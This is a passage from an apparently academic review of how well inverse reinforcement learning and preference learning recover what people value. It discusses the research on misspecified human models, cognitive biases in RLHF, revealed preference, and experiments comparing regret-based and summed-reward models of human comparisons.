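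The driver could take a similar test. Suppose she started taking the river road to stop at the bakery, then gave up bread. If she still takes that road, she may be acting from habit, or she may have come to enjoy the river. Experimenters can remove other attractions from a laboratory task more easily than an analyst can remove them from a commute. Even in the laboratory, people are harder to test than rats. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce habits in people through extra training had failed.

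A person may also pursue something that she no longer enjoys. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the pull toward a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking". His group measured liking in rats by their facial reactions to tastes, such as licking their lips at sugar and gaping at something bitter. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, yet they reacted to sugar in their mouths as other rats do. Mice with raised dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward without showing more pleasure in it. Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that in addiction, too, wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines.

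IRL would give the dopamine-depleted rats a reward of about zero for sugar, since they don't seek it. That reward predicts their behavior, but their facial reactions show that it is wrong about their pleasure. Researchers can use these reactions to separate pursuit from enjoyment, which they can't do from choices alone, but only if they assume that licking the lips means pleasure. Neither choices nor facial reactions show what a person would endorse on reflection. Berridge's "wanting" is a pull that cues can trigger, and a smoker can feel it while sincerely wanting, in the ordinary sense, to quit.

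### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues used simulated demonstrators when they tried to learn the planner with a neural network, as described in the last section, so they could check both how well each method predicted actions and how good its inferred reward was. The demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally, five had biases such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and each of the six also had a noisier version. The researchers scored an inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting behavior earned.

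An appendix to the paper reports prediction on new grids where the rewards are in the same places but the walls have moved. The ranges below cover the twelve demonstrators, and the last column averages over them.

| How the method obtained planner and reward | Actions predicted correctly on new grids | Share of maximum true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in alternation, planner starts near-optimal | 55.6–63.3% | 85.0% |
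| Trained in alternation, no such start | 56.0–63.5% | −3.9% |
| Trained together, planner starts near-optimal | 56.1–63.7% | 86.4% |
| Trained together, no such start | 62.4–72.8% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 20.3–25.9% | 71.9% |

The two methods trained in alternation predict equally well, but one recovers a useful reward and the other recovers one that is slightly worse than useless. The difference comes from the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and predictive accuracy doesn't reveal it. The method that predicts best for all twelve demonstrators recovers almost nothing. It scores 2.6 percent for each of them, which suggests that the inferred reward hardly depended on the demonstrator.

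By contrast, the exact formula predicts only about a quarter of the actions, yet its rewards earn between 87 and 99 percent of the maximum for the six demonstrators without added noise. For two of the noisy demonstrators, they earn less than 9 percent. Shah and colleagues point out that accuracy is a harsh measure here because several actions are often equally good. But that applies to every row of the table, and it can't explain why equally accurate methods recover such different rewards. The grids are simple and the demonstrators aren't people, but the appendix clearly shows that a method's accuracy on new problems can be a poor guide to the quality of the reward it infers.

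### How wrong the planner can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the difference between the assumed policy and the real one by KL divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows when the person does things to which the model gives low probability. To isolate the effect of misspecification, they also assume that a correct model would determine the reward uniquely.

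The discouraging result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any finite record of a driver's steering and any model of how drivers steer, Hong and colleagues construct a possible driver who differs arbitrarily little from the model, in every situation and for every reward, but whose true reward is far from the one the analyst infers. The squared error is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. They change the driver's probabilities only at the exact angles in the record. Those angles take up almost none of the scale, so the changes barely affect the overall difference between the driver and the model, but the analyst infers the reward from those angles alone.

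Such a driver would be oddly likely to turn the wheel by 3.27 degrees and unlikely to turn it by 3.28. Hong and colleagues regard the construction as contrived, and the encouraging result rules it out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters vary. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, must not switch to vanilla because the reward for chocolate goes up. Under this condition,

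expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

When this condition holds, a better human model guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem. In its experiments with grid tasks and a moon-landing game, however, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward. These were toy tasks, but the experiments measured error in the reward itself, which is closer to what people value than prediction accuracy is.

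The bound is less useful to an analyst who has only behavior, because its divergence term compares the two policies at the true reward, while predictive fit compares them at the inferred reward. In the noisy version of the lunch example, the fit is perfect and the divergence at the inferred reward is zero. At the true reward, an unbiased softmax chooser would take cake less than 2 percent of the time, but the woman takes it 73 percent of the time, so the divergence is about 2.4. The analyst cannot calculate this number without already knowing what she values. Hong and colleagues also bound only the error in the reward parameters, not the regret, because a small disagreement between rewards can cause a large loss in some environments.

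Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the assumed planner are harmless. They count an inferred reward as close enough if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards give the same ranking only if they differ by potential shaping, positive rescaling, or moving reward among the possible results of an action without changing its average. An analyst can then tolerate a wrong planner exactly when the person behaves as that planner would under some reward equivalent to the true one.

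A wrong β is harmless by this standard because it only rescales the inferred reward. Present bias, however, can reverse the ranking. The woman at the lunch counter gets a reward of 6 from cake and 10 from salad, but the bias makes her behave like an unbiased person who gets 6 from cake and 5 from salad. If salad were worth 14 to her, the same bias would halve that to 7 and she would still choose the salad, so the analyst would at least get the order right. Whether a bias does damage can therefore depend on the rewards the analyst is trying to find.

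Skalse and Abate prove their results but don't test them on data. Their standard is pass or fail, so a reward that ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order fails, as does one that recommends the worst policy available. The two papers complement each other, since Hong and colleagues allow for degrees of error but need a smoothness condition to do so.

Biased behavior can even be more informative than rational behavior. *Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, gives an example with a hole near two rewards of different sizes. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from her move which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. This is a reason to model biases instead of averaging them away, but it helps only an observer who knows that she is an optimist. An observer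 who assumes she is rational might wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind falling in.

### Attention, foresight and annotators

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who notice only some of the objects around them, in order to estimate their biases. A driver with a bias to ignore ice will steer across it, and standard IRL would attribute this to a liking for ice. In one scenario, the wrong model of the driver's planning at least produced a bad fit that an analyst would notice. The best-fitting IRL model drove erratically, sometimes missed the goal and largely avoided one of the two ice patches that the simulated driver had crossed.

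Banerjee and colleagues assume that the reward is known and infer the bias, the opposite of the usual problem. They recovered the biases they had built into simulated drivers, and in scenes based on real traffic they needed about twelve minutes of driving for each one. On a simpler road, they estimated biases about ice and traffic cones well but those about parked cars less well, because the penalty for a crash is so large that drivers in the model tend to notice parked cars anyway. So the biases that could have the worst consequences may be the hardest to detect. The method has not been tested on human drivers, for whom the reward would have to be determined some other way.

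People also differ in how far ahead they look. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which planning depth varies with the situation. The model was fitted to 52 people in a simulated street-crossing task and 47 in a highway game. On held-out episodes, it predicted 64.7 and 71.8 percent of actions, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method. However, the most accurate method, at 68.9 and 79.4 percent, was a network that copied people's actions without inferring any reward, so predictive accuracy alone can't show that a method has found what people value.

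Besides testing predictions, Kim and colleagues compared the rewards from their method with those from the standard one. The two correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. This is some evidence that the inferred rewards are stable, but two related methods can share a mistake. They also compared the inferred planning depth with questionnaires. More anxious people varied their depth less, though the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers took task scores into account. More impulsive people shifted their depth more near other vehicles on the highway, but the corresponding result for crossing was not significant. The questionnaires provide independent evidence about the planner, which few papers in this field offer, but they don't test whether the inferred reward is right.

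For chatbots, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes giving each of an annotator's choices between answers its own β. A language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a known bias, and training then gives suspicious choices less weight. The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger such biases, such as the Linda problem, in which most people think that a woman described as a committed activist is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated the labels instead of collecting them from human annotators, and made the biased answer win three times out of four.

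On the larger of two question sets, a model trained on these labels with a fixed β answered correctly 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before this training, because it had learned what its annotators preferred. When the model was trained with a separate β for each choice, its accuracy was 67.6 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from biases that the judge could recognize. Where the judge did little better than guessing, accuracy improved by at most one percentage point.

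This is a test against correct answers, so it goes further than a test of prediction. But the Linda problem has a correct answer because probability theory supplies one, and the choice between cake and salad has no such answer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* assumes that people have true preferences underneath their biased ones, and acknowledges that letting a language model overrule what they said risks paternalism. It answers that the method intervenes only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That is a fair defense for questions about probability, but applying the method to lunch would first require knowing whether the woman has a true preference, and whether she has it at noon or the evening before.

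## Is there a settled fact about what people value?

To validate an inferred reward, an analyst needs something to compare it with. The woman at the lunch counter takes cake if she chooses at noon but salad if she orders the evening before, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether she has a preference that makes one of those choices right. Some hold that her choices are her preferences, while others hold that she has true preferences that her choices don't always match because she makes mistakes. Still others doubt that she has a settled preference, or that an AI system should look for one.

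### Choice as the definition of preference

In older economic theories, a person prefers whatever gives her more pleasure or satisfaction, and her choices follow from that. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory instead starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of choice behavior. On this view, saying that the woman prefers cake means that she takes it when she could have had salad.

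The best argument for this view is that it leaves people in charge of their own lives. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) suggest in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that choices may deserve respect in themselves, not because they reflect something else. An AI system that orders what the woman would have ordered doesn't need a theory of her mind, and it can't override her by claiming to know what she wants. On this view, validation is trivial in the sense that a reward that fits all her choices has nothing further to match. But it must fit all of them, so the log-probability reward from the bakery example would fail once the bakery closed.

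Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that revealed preference theory makes sense only if choices reveal something besides themselves, since otherwise it is unclear why anyone should expect them to be consistent. He also discussed the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. If they follow a code of silence, they act as if each cared about the other's sentence, but each may still care only about his own.

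The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) report in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, he defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant to how much she values the options. The trips of the driver who imagines roadworks show that she prefers the river road to a highway with a closed lane, but not how she ranks it against the clear highway that is actually there. A defender of revealed preference can describe the options as the driver sees them, but that requires knowing her beliefs, which her trips don't reveal.

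An analyst might be able to learn the driver's beliefs from her bets, using a method by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin that Infante and colleagues describe. Suppose she can bet either that the lane is closed or that a coin will land heads, and she wins $20 if she is right. If she bets on the lane, she presumably thinks it more likely than not that the lane is closed. An analyst who checks the road and finds the lane open can then work out which route she would take if she knew that. The method uses only choices and facts about the road, but it treats some of her trips as mistakes, so anyone who uses it must drop the assumption that she prefers whatever she does.

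### Preferences beneath error

Many behavioral economists likewise treat some inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes, which Hausman calls preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In the model of Alice and the donut store, counting the undiscounted reward as what she wants is also preference purification. One argument for this approach is that people often disown choices when they learn more, and someone who wants to help them needs a way to take that into account.

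Bernheim and Rangel give a procedure for setting some choices aside, but they take no position on whether people have true preferences. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an ancillary condition, a feature that may affect the choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to evaluating it, such as the time of choosing or the order of a list. The analyst then selects the welfare-relevant domain, the set of situations whose choices will count. Within that domain, an option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

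Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles, so it can't rank cake above salad, salad above soup and soup above cake. It also never implies that a person could have improved on a choice that counts. But it doesn't rank options when her choices between them conflict. The "never" in its definition is also strict. The driver took the highway on five days out of twenty, so neither road is unambiguously chosen over the other unless something relevant, such as an early meeting, distinguishes those days.

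If the woman always takes cake at the counter but always orders salad in advance, the analyst's conclusion about what she values depends on which choices the analyst disregards.

| Choices set aside | Choices that count | Verdict on cake and salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | None |
| Those at the counter | Advance orders | Salad is better |
| Advance orders | Those at the counter | Cake is better |

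Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of conflict and give a reason for excluding each choice. An advance order avoids whatever weakens self-control when the food is in front of her, which is a reason to exclude the immediate choice. But people may think about a reward too abstractly in advance and properly appreciate it only in the moment, which is a reason to exclude the advance order. We can't tell from the pattern of choices which reason is better.

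Asking the woman to choose which of her choices should count would not be a neutral test, because she would have to answer before lunch, when the cake is as far away as it is for an advance order. Bernheim and Rangel add that such a choice is just one more choice situation. Giving it special authority requires a reason, and a further choice about which choices count would need the same kind of reason. Counting how often she does each thing doesn't help much either, because there are many ways to count, and she may think most clearly in a rare situation.

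Their main proposal is to set aside situations in which a person misperceives her options because of faulty attention, memory, forecasting or learning. A choice made in one of these suspect situations counts as a mistake if her other choices contradict it. For instance, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. Evidence other than choices can help identify suspect situations. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that repeated drug use makes part of the brain's forecasting system malfunction around cues associated with the drug. They concluded that choices made away from those cues are better guides.

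If the sight of cake had a similar effect on the woman, an analyst could set aside her choices at the counter. But if she knows how cake will affect her afternoon and takes it anyway, she has not misperceived anything, and the conflict remains. The rule works better for the driver, whose belief about the roadworks is plainly false. But applying it means discarding all twenty of her trips, because she held that belief on every one. To learn which road she prefers, the analyst would have to tell her the roadworks are over and see which one she takes.

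*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends a broader account of error called resource rationality, which explains apparently irrational behavior as a sensible use of limited time and computing power. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. Under this account, decisions that follow longer deliberation get more weight, and its supporters hope it will constrain the planner more sensibly than a general preference for simple explanations. It still requires the assumption that what the woman would do after more thought is a better guide to what she values than what she does now.

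Under any of these approaches, whether a reward passes validation depends on the analyst's rule for which choices count as mistakes. A reward that favors salad passes if the analyst sets aside choices at the counter and fails if he sets aside advance orders. More held-out choices can't settle which rule is right, because the rule determines which of them count. The analyst can state the rule openly and check how much the conclusion changes under another one, as Bernheim and Rangel suggest for disputed cases.

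### Doubts about an inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification presupposes an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent reasoner who has the person's true preferences but is trapped inside a psychological shell that causes lapses of attention and self-control. They point out that behavioral economists explain the psychology of the lapses but never that of the agent.

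Infante and colleagues set their central thought experiment in a cafeteria, an example borrowed from Sunstein and Thaler. A customer called Joe takes cream cake when it is displayed at the front and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall, he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he violates no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. If a rational agent had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking, and there is little sense in which Joe already had it. Like the cafeteria's director, an AI system that arranges people's options influences their choices, and it then learns from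 those choices.

Experiments provide many cases like Joe's. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much they would sell it for, and asked others whether they would rather have a mug or various sums of money. Both groups could leave with a mug or with the same amounts of cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among sellers and $3.12 among choosers. It seems irrational for the wording to matter so much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose snacks to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. So even a choice made a week ahead can depend on when the person makes it, which weakens the case for treating the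 woman's evening plan as her true preference.

Infante and colleagues also criticize a method that closely resembles fitting a biased planner and then discarding the bias. The health economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker, who proposed it, consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The method is to fit a model in which the patient distorts probabilities, replace the distorted probabilities with the true ones, and use the corrected model to choose the treatment.

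Infante and colleagues test this idea on the Allais paradox. One pair of options offers $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. A second pair offers an 11 percent chance of $500,000 or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain money in the first pair but try for the larger prize in the second. In both pairs, trying for the larger prize lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point, but the fall from 100 to 99 percent feels bigger than the fall from 11 to 10. The method treats that difference as an error. Yet these people know the probabilities, so the fact that a model with false beliefs fits their choices doesn't show that they reasoned badly. Likewise, a bias estimated in IRL is only part of a model that fits a person's choices, unless there is separate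 evidence that the person made that error.

Reflection doesn't necessarily uncover a preference that already existed. The statistician Leonard Savage made the paradoxical choices himself, although they violated his own theory. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered lottery tickets, changed one of his answers and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had introduced a third choice that he felt more confident about, and used it to decide which of his first two answers to keep. A different train of thought might have led him to change the other answer. An analyst who wants to infer people's reflective preferences should therefore check whether different ways of thinking through a choice lead them to the same answer.

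### Preferences built by the question

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between bets and later to bid for each bet separately. In each pair, one bet had a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often bid more for the other one.

A transcript of an interview after one such experiment, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, records one student's bids and choices. Bet A gave him 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 chances of losing 150. Bet B gave him 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and one chance of losing 100. The average payoffs were about 385 points for A and 386 for B. He chose B all three times, but he bid 500, 650 and 550 points for A and 400 each time for B. When the interviewer asked whether he was satisfied with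 his bids and choices, he said yes.

A reward fitted to his choices and a reward fitted to his bids would each predict held-out data of the kind it was fitted to, but they would rank the bets in opposite orders. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that a person making a bid starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downward, so the prize influences his bid more than the odds do. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Kim, Seligman and Kable later tracked people's eyes during both tasks and found that they looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when bidding. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already have. The same could be true of people who compare chatbots' answers to train an AI system.

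This evidence doesn't show that people construct all their preferences on the spot. The student's two bets were worth almost the same on average, so a small shift of attention was enough to reverse his ranking of them. Nothing in his answers suggests that he would rather lose 100 points than win 400. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a defense of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how well she reasons). That answers the psychological objection, since the standard of consistency no longer has to describe a mechanism in anyone's head. But Savage could have made his attitudes consistent by changing either answer, so an analyst may still find several consistent sets of preferences that are equally close to the person's original ones.

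If people construct some of their preferences in this way, validating an inferred reward means checking whether the same ranking appears when people choose, bid, decide in advance or see the options in a different order. Repeating a single procedure isn't enough, as the student's three identical choices show. If the ranking stays the same across procedures, the reward describes something lasting about the person, though this could be a habit or a false belief. If the ranking changes, there may be no fact about which one is correct. Infante and colleagues allow that a doctor might still make a patient's answers consistent to reach a decision, which they call regularization, as long as nobody claims that the patient had those consistent preferences all along.

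### Values and social roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* agrees that people construct their preferences, and argues that they do so from reasons and values. It calls preference a thin concept, because a preference only ranks one option above another. Values such as honesty, beauty and health are thick, because they also describe what they apply to. An analyst who knows that the driver takes the river road for its beauty can therefore guess what she will do after someone builds warehouses along the bank, which he couldn't do from her ranking of the two roads alone.

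A person's values may also not combine into a single number. The paper gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better option, but she may still find neither better. An ordinary reward function can't represent this because it must either rank one option higher or score them equally. The paper suggests modeling such decisions in three steps: the person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then acts. Choices alone may reveal too little about the first two steps, so the paper proposes combining data on choices with what language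 models have learned about how people use evaluative words.

The paper concludes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. A narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general-purpose assistant those of a good assistant. Fitting a reward to behavior would still be reasonable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. If people agreed to expect it of an assistant, a system serving the woman at the lunch counter might need to keep to her advance order, let her change it easily and never hide the cake from her. The system would no longer need to discover whether she is really a cake lover.

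The strongest reason to accept this proposal is that people can agree on how an assistant should behave while disagreeing about what is good for its user, or about whether she has true preferences. But the proposal still requires inferring what people want. The paper says that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped, so a norm of helpfulness still leaves the question of which of her goals to infer. People's opinions about norms may also depend on how someone asks for them, as the student's valuations did. The paper presents its arguments as a critical review and a research agenda, not as decisive proof.

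Validation then means checking the system's conduct against agreed standards, such as whether it respects a cancellation or asks before acting on a doubtful inference. A close fit to the user's past choices would matter only where the standards call for it. Good conduct would not show that the inferred reward matches the user's values.

### Agreement about clear mistakes

People who disagree about this may still agree about many cases. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. In some retail energy markets, suppliers sell the same product at different prices, and customers facing complicated tariffs often fail to find the cheapest. We can reasonably assume that they would rather pay less. Anyone can rank the tariffs by price without relying on the customers' judgments, but there is no comparable way to rank cake and salad.

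An analyst can use such cases to test an inferred reward without first deciding what preferences are. If the reward implies that people like paying more for the same electricity, or that American tourists like being hit by cars, the method has inferred a goal from a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel give some theoretical support for relying on partial agreement. They prove that as a person's departures from standard rational choice shrink, their framework's conclusions approach those of ordinary welfare economics. An analyst can therefore ignore the anomalies with little loss when people are nearly consistent.

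This may be enough for many uses, including most route planning, where nearly everyone would rather arrive sooner if the routes are otherwise alike. But routes often differ in other ways, and then agreement ends at about the point where someone might have a reason to take the river road. For lunch it ends sooner. If the counter also sold a stale sandwich that the woman never took when cake or salad was available, every rule in the table above would rank the sandwich last, but the rules would still differ on what to order for her.

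## What do experiments with known rewards show?

An experimenter can avoid the dispute over what someone values by setting the reward. If a laboratory pays a woman a dollar for every blue chip she collects and nothing for a red one, the experimenter knows her goal and can check whether a method that uses only her choices infers the same reward. Tests on simulated agents also start from a known reward, but there the researcher writes the planner, which turns the reward into choices. In experiments with people, the participants do their own planning and make their own errors.

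### Paying people to want something

Economists call a value created in this way an induced value. Smith (1976) set out the theory behind the practice in *Experimental economics*. In a typical market experiment, the experimenter promises a buyer $5 for a token that has no other use. The buyer gains $2 if she buys the token for $3 and loses money if she pays more than $5. An experimenter who sets such values for every buyer and seller knows supply and demand before anyone trades.

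The method works only if people prefer more money to less and their earnings depend on their choices in a way they understand. The earnings must also outweigh other motives, such as boredom, enjoyment of the game, or a wish to please the experimenter. Smith later called this condition dominance. Experimenters often keep each person's pay private so that envy or generosity doesn't affect their choices. If any of these conditions fails, the participant is pursuing something other than the reward the experimenter assigned.

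Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, show how easily people can misunderstand the choice they are given. They gave each participant a card that the experimenter would redeem for $2, and asked for the lowest price at which she would sell it. The experimenter then revealed a randomly drawn price. If it was at least as high as her price, she sold the card for the drawn price. Otherwise, she redeemed it for $2. The best answer is exactly $2, because asking for $3 means missing any offer between $2 and $3, and asking for $1 risks selling the card for less than $2. Only about 17 percent of participants gave the right price on their first try.

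Cason and Plott trace the errors to a misconception that some participants had about the task. Suppose that a participant thinks she will receive the price she asks for, as in an ordinary sale, and that drawn prices are spread evenly from $0 to $6. If she asks for b dollars, she expects to sell with probability (6 − b)/6 and to redeem the card otherwise, so she expects

b·(6 − b)/6 + 2·b/6 = (8b − b²)/6,

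which is highest when b is 4. An analyst who reads her price as her valuation would conclude that a $2 card is worth $4 to her. If the drawn prices went up to $8 instead, the same mistake would lead her to ask for $5. The analyst might then conclude that her valuation of the card depends on an irrelevant detail of the setting, and invent an unusual preference to explain it. She has the ordinary preference for more money and has misunderstood the rules.

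This complicates some of the evidence that people construct their preferences while answering, because much of it also comes from prices that people name. Part of what looks like an unstable preference may be confusion about an unfamiliar procedure. It is still a hypothesis that people mistake the pricing task for a different one, and other mistakes could also produce prices above $2. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* tests this hypothesis by comparing how people behave in the pricing task with how they behave in the task they supposedly mistake it for.

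A guessing game raises the same problem. Two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of their average wins. The lower number is always closer, so nobody can do better than choosing zero, yet most people choose another number. Researchers had taken this to mean that people can't reason strategically. *The control of game form recognition in experiments* attributes these choices to instructions and procedures that led people to misunderstand the game. In both experiments, the researchers could recognize a mistake only because they knew what the participants stood to gain.

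### Do people judge by results or by decisions?

The experiments closest to reward inference rely on comparisons like those used to train chatbots' reward models. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip of behavior that collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption against the alternative that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much its actions lose compared with the best ones available.

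The two assumptions can lead to very different predictions. Suppose each step costs a traveler one point until she reaches her goal. In one clip she takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will be evenly split between them. But the steps away waste two moves and require two more to undo, so their regret is 4, while the steps toward the goal have a regret of 0. The same softmax formula applied to regret predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the clip that moves toward the goal.

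Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each ordinary road cell cost 1 dollar and each brick cell cost 2, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. The workers practiced on small maps that each taught one or two of these rules. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

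Regret predicted the comparisons better than summed reward did. The average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each answer) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for a typical answer. The gap between regret and summed reward is small, but other results also favor regret. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

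The researchers then hid the reward, inferred one from the comparisons under each assumption, and measured how well a van following the inferred reward would score under the rules the workers had learned. They counted a score above 0.9 as near-optimal, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. With about 180 comparisons or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, though scores were usually a little higher under the regret assumption. With between 18 and 91 comparisons, the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often.

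So an assumption that describes people less accurately can still recover a reward that works. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) takes up the case where people judge by regret but the method reads their judgments as summed reward. The method then learns each action's advantage, its value minus that of the best action available. When nothing is left to chance, the advantage is

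r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

where V\* is the most that anyone can earn from a state onward. This is the true reward after potential shaping, so the best route stays the same. That may partly explain why summed reward did so well once it had enough data. It also means that good driving on the original map doesn't show that the method learned what a sheep or a coin is worth. Testing the inferred reward on other maps with the same rules, as Knox and colleagues also did, is a stricter check.

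The success of summed reward also depended on help from the researchers. As with chatbots' scores, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the model's predictions about two clips of the same length. That would be harmless in a game that goes on forever, but the van's trip ends at the destination. If each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes it +1, and the best plan may be to drive around and never arrive. Knox and colleagues report that in games of this kind summed reward did catastrophically badly without a fix for this problem. The summed-reward model also did worse than random driving at first. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could see that the model needed help, and they collected a second batch of comparisons solely for that purpose.

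Regret has a firmer theoretical basis than summed reward. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret, any reward that best fits unlimited comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true one. They also prove that this may not hold if people compare clips by summed reward. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, while declining it gives 0. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks winning above declining and declining above losing. She would rank them the same way if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would no longer be worth taking. The proof for regret assumes that people can recognize the best action, which the delivery task was designed to make hard.

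### Changing people to suit the model

If a method assumes the wrong planner, a researcher can look for a better assumption or try to make people behave as the method assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach with similar delivery games. They aimed to change how people turn a reward into comparisons without changing the reward.

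In one experiment, some participants saw each clip's summed reward on the screen while comparing clips, others saw each clip's regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. In another, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practiced judging clips by it, and then compared clips without seeing the numbers. The researchers compared each group with its controls and inferred a reward by assuming that people judged clips by the quantity the group had been shown or taught.

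| Intervention | Participants (controls) | Did choices fit the assumption better? | Did the inferred rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing summed reward | 39 (42) | Yes | Yes, except for a tie with the most data |
| Showing regret | 43 (42) | Yes | Broadly yes |
| Training in summed reward | 10 (10) | Yes | No, recovery was comparatively poor |
| Training in regret | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |

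The third row matters most for behavioral validation. After training in summed reward, people's choices matched the method's assumption more closely, yet the method was worse at recovering a useful reward from them, possibly because training made their answers more consistent. The proof about gambles and a similar one for games without chance concern people who judge by summed reward and never err. Errors can help because people who sometimes pick the worse clip do so more often when the two clips are close in summed reward, so the error rate indicates how large the difference is. This explanation is tentative because each group had only ten people.

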